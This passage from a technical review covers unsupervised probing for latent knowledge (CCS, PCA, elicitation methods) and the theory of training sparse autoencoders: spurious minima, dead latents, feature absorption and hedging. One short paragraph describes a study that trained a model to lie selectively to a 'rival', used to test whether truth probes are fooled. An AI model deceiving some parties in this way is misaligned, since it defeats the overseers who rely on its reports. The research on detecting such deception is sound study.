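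In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Without these words, the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well on Chinchilla. Adding the words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and many of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. The effect depended on the data and the model. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the random words.

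Next, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and on Chinchilla the CCS runs no longer split into two groups. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, while they used five for T5-FLAN-XXL. They caution that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. The probes could just be detecting whether her word matches the word at the end of the prompt, which is the kind of combination a linear probe needs.

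In the third experiment, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering topic questions correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt did not state her opinion on the question itself. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave her wrong answer for companies, while PCA and k-means, which have no consistency term, mostly stayed accurate. So methods without that term are not always more susceptible to distracting features.

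In ordinary use, CCS and PCA give similar results. In Burns and colleagues' original tests, the top principal component reached 70.1% accuracy, 1.1 percentage points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This agreement fits their view that consistency contributes little, though some of it could come from questions that are hard for any probe.

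Schouten and Bloem attribute the similarity to the confidence term. For a θ of fixed length, outputs near 0 or 1 require activations that extend far along θ, so the term favours directions of high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with the leading components. This preference for high variance also helps accuracy. On Amazon reviews, removing the confidence term cut accuracy from 93% to 67%, and ruling out the constant output of 0.5 by other means did not restore it.

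### Why better restarts don't settle the question

The accuracy of CCS can depend heavily on its random start. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 probes per dataset on Llama 2 7B. Every probe reached 99% accuracy on simple statements about which country a city is in, but accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss can help if the inaccurate probes have a higher loss.

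Keeping the lowest-loss probe from several restarts cannot help when a wrong probe has a loss as low as the right one. In the experiment with random words, a "Banana" probe and a sentiment probe could both come close to zero loss. Any remaining difference in loss would reflect how consistent and confident the probes are, not which one tracks the review's sentiment. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, most runs on Chinchilla had already settled on the wrong feature, so there was little disagreement between runs to resolve.

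Schouten and Bloem removed the random starts. Their method finds the unit vector θ that minimizes the sum of (θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻) over all pairs, so that the two activations in each pair project far from zero on opposite sides. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, which is unique up to sign unless two eigenvalues are equal. The method matched CCS on datasets where CCS was stable and reached 82% on SNLI.

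On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the same method scored only 53%. The most extreme examples along its top direction differed in sentiment, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy. The method is deterministic, but on COPA it ranks sentiment above truth. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, so an even spread can serve as a warning. It doesn't show which of several strong directions is truth, though. Schouten and Bloem identified the two on COPA by reading examples and checking labels.

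### Replies and later fixes

Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, had suggested a way around the ambiguity. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, other features may behave like truth, but few enough that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would be useful to a model trained on internet text, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, had also built several distinct probes with low loss and high accuracy, so even good performance does not identify a unique direction.

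Farquhar's team said in *Discussion* (2023), a post about the paper, that they were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies. They were about 70% confident that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not, which allows for the possibility that methods using more structure than negation might help.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, the combination of "Banana" with the answer has the same value for every "Yes" text in that cluster, so subtracting the cluster's "Yes" average removes it. This works only if the clusters group the prompts by the distractor and not by truth.

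Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replace the probe with a search for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the language model can predict from one another. Their method beat the best CCS probe from any layer by 77% to 67% on school mathematics problems, and by 91% to 63% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These benchmarks show that the labels are often right, but they don't test what happens when another property is easier to predict than truth.

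Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran such tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They added a professor's opinion to mathematics problems, and the opinion agreed at random with one of two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, including prompting methods that use no probe. Unusual punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, every method that lacked labels for the task, except ensembles of PCA probes, gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve results on the problems with the professor's opinion. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but no technique was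 reliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers.

Labels also fail to remove the ambiguity if two properties coincide on all the labelled examples. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on labelled ally cases ranked the rival cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of case ranked them perfectly, though it also had about twice as many examples.

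## Where autoencoder training gets stuck

SAE training may never reach the lowest loss, even when the true dictionary has it. CCS, by contrast, can fail even when training does find the lowest loss. Gradient descent follows the local slope downhill, so it can get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest loss unless the loss is convex. A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line connecting its values at those settings.

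The freedom to reorder latents is enough to make the SAE loss non-convex. Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) each appear alone with strength 1, and a ReLU SAE has two latents and no offsets. If latent 1 detects and reconstructs feature 1, and latent 2 does the same for feature 2, the error is zero, and it is still zero if the latents are swapped. Halfway between these two settings, every weight is ½ and the SAE reconstructs both features as (½, ½). The total squared error there is 1, whereas a convex loss would also be zero at that midpoint.

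This does no harm if every minimum is a reordering of the true dictionary, because training then finds the same features whichever minimum it reaches. But there may be other minima.

### What classical theory guarantees

*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) gives conditions under which the true dictionary is at least a local minimum. The loss is the total absolute strength of the codes, minimized over all dictionaries of unit vectors that reproduce the data exactly. The analysis assumes as many features as dimensions, with each strength either zero or drawn from a Gaussian. If the true directions are close enough to perpendicular, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum once there are about a constant times K log K samples, where K is the number of features. This is far fewer than the combinatorially many samples needed by the uniqueness theorems for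 sparse data, and some of the samples may lack a sparse code.

The result guarantees success only from a good starting point, because other local minima may exist. Gribonval and Schnass rarely found such minima in simulations with two features when the data were sparse enough, but they left the general case open.

*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) uses a different loss and gives a guarantee for every starting point. It also assumes as many features as dimensions, so A is invertible and the strength of each feature is a linear function q·x of the activation x. One can then search for a unit vector q that makes q·x zero on most inputs. With high probability, the loss has no spurious minima. It has saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the loss still falls in some direction, and the algorithm uses the curvature of the loss to escape them. The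 algorithm works even when a constant fraction of the strengths is nonzero. With superposition, however, there is usually no q for which q·x depends on only one feature.

*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that allows more features than dimensions but must start from a dictionary close to the true one. It alternates between computing sparse codes with the current dictionary and taking a gradient step on the dictionary with those codes fixed. If the true codes were known, the loss would be convex in the dictionary. Near the true dictionary, the computed codes are accurate enough that each step still shrinks the distance to it by a constant factor, until a small error remains.

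"Near" means that each column starts within a small constant times 1/log n of its true direction, where n is the dimension. For n = 768, 1/log n is about 0.15. A random start is typically about 1.3 away from even the closest of 16,384 directions. Arora and colleagues therefore provide a separate procedure that finds a good start from the data, but standard SAE training has no such step. Their model also requires a feature's strength to average zero when the feature is active, whereas SAE strengths are nonnegative. Training may still work without a guarantee, since Arora and colleagues note that simple heuristics had far outperformed the earlier algorithms that came with proofs.

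### A simplified loss for autoencoders

These classical results don't cover an encoder that learns together with the decoder. Tang and colleagues analyse this case with the simplified loss from the start of this report, which counts only inputs with one active feature. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the loss is

Σᵢ mᵢ‖wᵢ − Dσ(Ewᵢ)‖²,

where mᵢ is the probability that feature i is active alone, times its mean squared strength.

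The simplification requires extremely sparse data. With n features, each active with probability q, the simplified loss differs from the full loss by at most n²q²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. The theorem assumes q ≤ 1/n, or at most one active feature per input on average. At q = 1/n the bound equals C and is uninformative, so it is useful only when most inputs contain no active features. The synthetic benchmark in the same paper has 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, so an input contains 10 active features on average and only about 0.04% of inputs contain exactly one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may degrade badly at realistic sparsity.

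Suppose we fix which features activate which latents in this simplified problem. The reconstruction is then linear in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and linear in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, so the squared error is convex in either one alone but not in both together. For example, with one feature of length 1 and one latent, the error is (1 − de)² for encoder weight e and decoder weight d. It is zero at d = 2, e = ½ and at d = ½, e = 2, but 0.32 at the midpoint.

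The loss is zero exactly when wᵢ = Dσ(Ewᵢ) for every feature. For the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), a ReLU SAE can satisfy both equations with encoder directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) and decoder vectors (⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔). Feature 1 then has the code (2, 1), which gives

2·(⅔, −⅓) + 1·(−⅓, ⅔) = (1, 0).

Feature 2 works the same way, yet no encoder direction or decoder vector points along a true feature. Tang and colleagues attribute such solutions to having more latents than features, but this example has two latents and two features. The solution relies on both latents being active for a single feature, so a limit of one active latent would rule it out, and an L1 penalty would discourage it.

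### One latent for two features

The stuck SAE from the start of this report obeys that limit. Latent 1 responds to both features with strength 1 and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while latent 2 is dead. To see what holds it there, let e = (e₁, e₂) be the encoder weights of latent 1 and d its decoder vector. With both features weighted equally, the loss is

‖(1, 0) − e₁d‖² + ‖(0, 1) − e₂d‖² = 2 − 2e·d + ‖e‖²‖d‖².

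The gradient for the decoder is zero when d = e/‖e‖², and the gradient for the encoder is zero when e = d/‖d‖². The weights e = (1, 1) and d = (½, ½) satisfy both conditions, as does every other positive e with its best decoder vector. Substituting d = e/‖e‖² into the loss gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 for any direction of e.

| Encoder of latent 1 | Best decoder vector | Error on feature 1 | Error on feature 2 | Loss |
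|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, latent 1 represents feature 1 perfectly, but the loss is no lower than for the even mixture. One latent can't reconstruct two perpendicular features, so reconstructing one better means reconstructing the other worse. The dead latent is therefore the obstacle, because as long as it stays dead, specialising latent 1 doesn't lower the loss.

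Tang and colleagues call the stuck point a partial optimum, which means that changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, though changing both together sometimes can. In the last row of the table, for example, all the weights of latent 2 are zero. Changing only its encoder has no effect because its decoder vector is still zero, and changing only its decoder vector has no effect because the latent is still never active. But if both become (0, ε) for some small ε, the error on feature 2 drops from 1 to (1 − ε²)², so this partial optimum is not a local minimum.

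Training can get stuck at the solution in the first row. Latent 1 responds to both features with strength 1. Only one latent can be active at a time, so latent 2 stays inactive if its response is tiny, and no small change to the weights reduces the error. With a plain ReLU and no such limit, latent 2 could respond weakly to feature 1 alongside latent 1 and start correcting the error. The limit rules out the misaligned zero-loss solution, but it also causes training to get stuck here.

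Tang and colleagues state a theorem about how common such traps are. It covers every achievable pattern in which each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. If there are at least as many latents as features, any such pattern leaves at least one latent dead. According to the theorem, each pattern has a partial optimum with a positive loss, but the proof mishandles the encoder gradient by treating a vector as a single number.

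A small change to the example shows that the claim is too strong. If feature 1 has twice the weight of feature 2, perhaps because it appears twice as often, then the best decoder vector for e = (1, 1) is (⅔, ⅓), and the encoder gradient is no longer zero. No positive e makes both gradients zero. Training strengthens the mixed latent's response to feature 1 and weakens its response to feature 2, which eventually lets latent 2 compete for feature 2 if it responds to that feature at all. The example proves that spurious minima exist, but it depends on an exact balance between the features, and the paper doesn't establish that such minima are everywhere.

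### Bringing dead latents back

Practitioners were already trying to fix dead latents before this analysis. One method was resampling, which gives dead latents new weights aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly. In the example, we could reset the encoder of latent 2 to (0, 1.1). Latent 2 would then win on feature 2 and latent 1 would win on feature 1, so each could learn one feature. A reset to (0, 0.9) would fail, because latent 1 would still win on feature 2.

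Tang and colleagues tested resampling on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 latents and 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens each. Resampling after the first 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than standard training. The result fits their explanation, but a lower loss doesn't show that the revived latents represent real features or that another run would find the same ones.

A gentler alternative is to add an auxiliary loss, a second reconstruction error computed using only the dead latents that respond most strongly to the input. These latents then receive a gradient even when they are not in the main code.

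Many SAE implementations also start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent detects the same direction it reconstructs. For a latent with unit vector d that is active alone, the squared error is then ‖x‖² − (d·x)², which is always lower than the error from reconstructing nothing. With unrelated encoder and decoder directions, an active latent can easily increase the error at first, and training may then switch it off. But matching directions can't free an SAE that is already stuck. In the two-feature trap, latent 1's encoder and decoder already point the same way.

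### What anchors add

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which gives the autoencoder some of the true directions in advance. It reserves one latent for each known direction and penalizes the squared distance between that direction and the latent's encoder and decoder weights.

The benchmark places 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trains SAEs with 16,000 latents. In the anchored runs, 100 features serve as anchors, and the scores cover only the other 900. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. The table includes three SAE variants. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of each input, and Matryoshka SAEs add up the reconstruction errors at several sparsity levels.

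| SAE | Recovered | Recovered with anchors | Mean best cosine | Mean best cosine with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |

Supplying a tenth of the features as anchors improved recovery of the rest by 3 to 5 percentage points for the three SAEs that already worked, but it didn't make the other two work. The choice of k mattered more. Without anchors, a TopK SAE recovered 86.7% of the features at k = 128, 93.9% at k = 64 and all of them at k = 32. Anchors made little difference at any of these values.

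The test also covers only the encoder. In superposition, an encoder direction may have to tilt away from its feature to avoid responding to similar features, so an SAE with correct decoder vectors could still fail the test.

One of the paper's follow-up experiments reports much larger gains, but its numbers are inconsistent. It lists a recovery rate of 85.5% and a mean best cosine of 0.292 for an anchored ReLU SAE. If 85.5% of the features had a match above 0.95, the mean would be at least 0.81. The main results also list a recovery rate of 0% for the same type of SAE on the same number of features.

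On real data, Tang and colleagues used image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. They treated the average embedding of each ImageNet class, such as a dog breed, as a true feature. With 30 of these averages as anchors, the share of class averages that a TopK SAE recovered rose from 0% to 24%, and the mean best cosine similarity from 0.52 to 0.85.

These anchors and the measure of success both come from human labels. The experiment shows that labels for some classes can steer an SAE towards directions for classes in general, but not that class averages are the features CLIP uses. Class averages also share what is common to all the images, so a latent pulled towards one average may end up close to many others. Anchors don't help to discover features that nobody has thought of, and discovering such features is a main reason for using an unsupervised method.

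### A training method with a recovery proof

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) addresses dead latents without supplying any directions. Its method, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's offset to control how often the latent is active. Gradient descent trains the other weights, while a separate rule sets the offsets, in practice every 50 steps. The rule lowers a latent's offset if the latent has been active on more than a target share of recent inputs, and raises it if the latent has been active on fewer than one in a million. A dead latent therefore becomes active again even though the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient.

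A single target would suit only features of similar frequency. According to the paper's theory, a latent learns a feature best when the latent's target is somewhat higher than the feature's frequency. For a feature present on 0.01% of inputs, the target should be above 0.01% and at most about 1%. The full method, Group Bias Adaptation, therefore divides the latents into groups with different targets. The default is 10 groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

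Chen and colleagues also prove that the features are identifiable under certain conditions. Each input must contain at most a constant number of features, with nonnegative strengths that are not too small on average. The feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. Any two features must also rarely occur together, meaning that among the inputs that contain one, the share that also contains the other is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

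Under these conditions, we can isolate feature i by averaging all the inputs that contain it. Its contribution remains, while each other feature appears in too few of those inputs to matter much. The theorem implies that the data have a smallest dictionary, and that any other dictionary meeting the conditions either nearly matches it or splits some of its directions into several. The theorem doesn't require knowing the number of features beforehand.

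The co-occurrence condition is hard to meet. For 32,768 features, 1/√n is about 0.6%, but "country" is active on 100% of the inputs where "Canada" is. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, so the condition matters for training as well as for the proof.

The recovery guarantee covers a simplified version of the method. The true directions are random Gaussian vectors, the encoder and decoder share their weights, and the offset stays fixed throughout training. Chen and colleagues justify the fixed offset by showing that the inputs to each latent keep roughly the same bell-shaped distribution during training, so one offset keeps the latent at its target. The latents' outputs are also too small to affect one another. If all features are strong enough and about equally common, then with high probability every feature ends up with a latent whose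 cosine similarity to it approaches 1 as the problem grows. Training takes a constant number of steps.

The proof gets a good starting point by using so many random latents that each feature has one that happens to align with it more than with any other feature. The negative offset keeps this latent inactive on most inputs without the feature, so its updates come mainly from inputs that contain the feature and move the latent closer to it. With n features, s of them present at equal strength in each input, and a target of p, the proof needs roughly n/pˢ latents. For 384 features, s = 3 and p = 1%, that is 384 million. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 latents in a simulation with these values, and they report that much smaller SAEs can recover all the features when the latents interact. The proof leaves out this interaction, in which one latent learns a feature and removes it from the remaining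 error, making other latents less likely to learn it.

The theorem also guarantees only that each feature has a matching latent. In an SAE that wide, nearly all the latents could be duplicates or noise. On a real network, where nobody knows the features, a researcher would still need a way to tell which latents to trust.

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. At the same sparsity, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed them about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty. It needed little tuning as long as the highest target was large enough and there were at least about 10 groups.

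They also compared three runs with different random seeds, counting a latent as consistent if both other runs contained a similar one. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but the L1 penalty was more consistent than Group Bias Adaptation in three of the four comparisons. These comparisons included only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents, ranked by peak activation or selectivity. That is about 200 or 33 latents out of 66,000, so the results provide little evidence about whether the rest of the dictionary would be consistent across seeds.

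## When the lowest loss belongs to the wrong features

Better training helps only if the true dictionary has the lowest loss. A different dictionary can have a lower loss, for example when one feature occurs only together with another.

### A parent and its child

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature lie along perpendicular unit vectors a and b. The parent could be "starts with S" and the child the word "short", so the child never occurs without the parent. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 20%, always at strength 1. The other 50% contain neither. One SAE has latents along a and b. A second SAE has latents along a and (a + b)/√2, and its first latent is inactive when the child is present.

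| Input | Share of inputs | Code with a and b | Code with a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a + b | 0.2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| neither | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average number of active latents | | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average L1 cost | | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the second SAE by either measure. A ReLU encoder can produce the second SAE's codes. For example, the encoder direction a − b gives 1 on the input a and 0 on the input a + b.

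No dictionary that reconstructs these inputs exactly has a lower L1 penalty than the second SAE. If decoder vectors have length 1, the strengths in a code must add up to at least the length of the activation, just as no route is shorter than the straight line. The second SAE reaches this minimum on every input.

Training can also reach the wrong dictionary gradually. Suppose the child's decoder vector is b + δa, rescaled to length 1. On inputs with both features, the parent's latent then only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ of a, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The earlier example of "country" and "Canada" had the same ambiguity, but the two dictionaries were tied there, whereas here the wrong one has the lower L1 penalty.

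A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but blending parent and child can still lower its error, as in the earlier example with one active latent per input. With k = 2, the two SAEs have the same error if no other features are present. In a real network, many other features compete for the k active latents, so covering parent and child with one latent frees another for a different feature and lowers the error.

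### Absorption in language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They produced it in synthetic data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE blended that pair but still recovered the other two.

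A latent that blends parent and child fixes the ratio between them, which causes errors if their strengths vary. In a test where the parent's strength varied, the parent's own latent acted as a weak correction, with a strength of 0.22 when both features were at 1 and 0 when the parent fell to 0.75. Even in an imperfect hierarchy, where 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's latent dropped from 1 to 0.67 when the child was present.

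Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a feature whose presence they could check, a word's first letter. They trained supervised probes on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with the latents of public SAEs. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

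Removing latent 1085 affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent active on "short". When the researchers took the probe's direction out of the latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction, which the SAE had stored in the latent for "short".

Their absorption rate is the fraction of words with a given letter, among those the probe gets right, that meet three conditions. The main latents for the letter must all be inactive. Removing one other latent must affect the model's answer far more than removing any other, and that latent must point at least slightly along the probe's direction.

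Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The absorption rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. The measured rate probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the parent's latent is weaker than it should be. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

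*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different collapse, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. In its model, each child is the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. If k children are active, using one parent latent leaves a squared error of α²k but requires k − 1 fewer active latents. The parent latent alone therefore gives a lower loss when the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for two children and α = 0.5.

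A direct comparison of losses on synthetic data matched this formula in all 30 settings, but that mostly checks the arithmetic. Trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted k in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia 160M, the geometry of the decoder vectors also followed the predicted ordering across held-out families of related words. However, Zhang and colleagues had chosen a different measure for each of the two layers after finding that their preregistered measure depended mostly on family size.

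### Too few latents, or too few at a time

Reconstruction error alone can also favour a blend if the SAE is too small. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the parent and child. If its decoder vector is a, the average squared error is 0.2, because the SAE misses b on 20% of inputs. The best direction is (2a + b)/√5, which halves the average error to 0.1. It makes a small error on every input that contains the parent, instead of a large error only on those that also contain b.

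Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). To measure it in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then checked whether the old decoder vectors had shifted along the new ones by more than chance, which would happen if the new latents had taken over features that the old ones had mixed in. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but was still above chance at 65,536.

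This makes absorption harder to fix. Matryoshka SAEs require small groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which reduces absorption. But each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so hedging increases. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) instead build parent-child pairs into the dictionary and report that their SAEs learn such pairs much better than existing designs.

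A wide SAE has the same problem if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the loss. Suppose an input contains features 1 and 2 at strength 1, but only latent 1 is active. Tilting latent 1 from feature 1 towards feature 2 by a small ε reduces the squared error by about 2ε. On inputs where feature 2 is absent or has its own active latent, the tilt adds an error of order ε². With ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 on the input with both features and rises from 0 to 0.01 on inputs with feature 1 alone. If some inputs contain both features but activate only latent 1, however rare they are, a small enough tilt lowers the average error.

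Their experiments confirm that training moves an SAE away from the true dictionary. They generated data from five perpendicular features, with two active on average, then started an SAE at the true dictionary and limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents. When feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, the latents for those four picked up a positive component of feature 0. When feature 0 tended to be absent if the others were present, they picked up a negative component. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

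The theorem explains only the positive case, because it always predicts a tilt towards the missing feature. It also predicts mixing for uncorrelated features, as long as they sometimes occur together. The proof assumes an SAE without offsets whose encoder and decoder share weights, which may be why the theorem's predictions differ from the experimental results.

Allowing too many active latents also causes problems. In the synthetic data with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE with 18 active latents mixed some features but still learned many correctly, whereas a limit of 5 damaged every latent. With 18 active latents, the true dictionary can still reconstruct everything exactly, so the mixed dictionary can match its loss but not beat it. Whether training can recover also depends on whether the limit starts too high or too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at 20 and lowered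 the limit to 11 during training, the SAE found the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong, apparently because training had settled in a spurious minimum.

### Choosing the number of active latents

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. Below the correct number, a dictionary of mixed features scores better on this plot than the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors in one SAE as a guide instead. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder vectors become more similar. For instance, two otherwise perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of 0.3 with a shared feature have a cosine of 0.09 with each other.

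On the synthetic data with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true number of active features. That remained roughly true when the 50 features were represented in only 40 dimensions.

They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200. Small sets of latents were best at predicting labelled properties, across more than 100 tasks, when around 200 latents were active. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so on this evidence most of them use too few.

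The measure is less precise in language models than in the synthetic tests. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was almost flat over a wide range, and its minimum was well away from the bend at 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct value, since at 750 active latents some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

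The best number of active latents also seems to depend on the features. In the absorption study, the public SAEs for the same model had the cleanest first-letter latents at 25 to 100 active latents, depending on the layer. The researchers caution against treating that range as an optimum, because the results varied from letter to letter.

There appear to be no independent tests of the cosine measure. Newer synthetic benchmarks also show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates large data sets with correlated and hierarchical features. On these data sets, SAEs using matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, improved reconstruction without learning the true features.

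*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for four other designs on the same benchmark. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents explained 89% of the variance in the activations, but the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.49. All four designs matched the true features better with 100 active latents than with 20, and the average for TopK rose from 0.64 to 0.83. These scores don't show whether the wrong features had the lowest loss or training failed to find features with lower loss.

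### Shrinking, vanishing and extreme sparsity

An SAE can have the right feature directions but compute the wrong feature strengths. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They assume that features occur independently with nonnegative strengths, and that the directions of features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons. Their first theorem is that, under these assumptions, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error if there are at least as many latents as features.

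If three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the true directions returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. The second feature was the strongest, but it now looks weaker than the first.

The reconstruction is exact, but the squared error in the strengths is 1.28. No decoder or training method can correct this error from the activation alone, because true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation.

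Cui and colleagues use the term feature vanishing for features that disappear altogether. In their example, three features lie in a plane, 120° apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because equal strengths on all three features cancel out, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. But the second feature is still active in that alternative, and the SAE's simple encoder misses it.

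This example also contradicts the first theorem. The SAE reconstructs the activation (0.17, 0.3) as (0, 0.3), whereas four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. With twice as many latents as dimensions, opposite pairs like these always give zero error, whatever the true features are. An objective without a sparsity penalty therefore cannot guarantee that a wide SAE recovers the true features.

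Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery succeeds in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every nonempty input contains a single feature. The theorem requires any two features to be at least 90° apart. The matching latent then returns the feature's correct strength, and every other latent receives a zero or negative input, which the ReLU sets to zero.

According to a further theorem, this solution is unique up to order if there are exactly as many latents as features. Opposite pairs are again an exception. If the four features are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a ReLU SAE with all four directions turned by 45° also has zero error. A limit of one active latent would rule out this solution, as it would the earlier misaligned ones.

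The 90° condition is very restrictive, because a d-dimensional space has room for at most 2d directions that meet it, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions. The synthetic test by Cui and colleagues places 200 features in 20 dimensions, far above the limit of 40. Each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser. This fits the theorem's general idea, but the test doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

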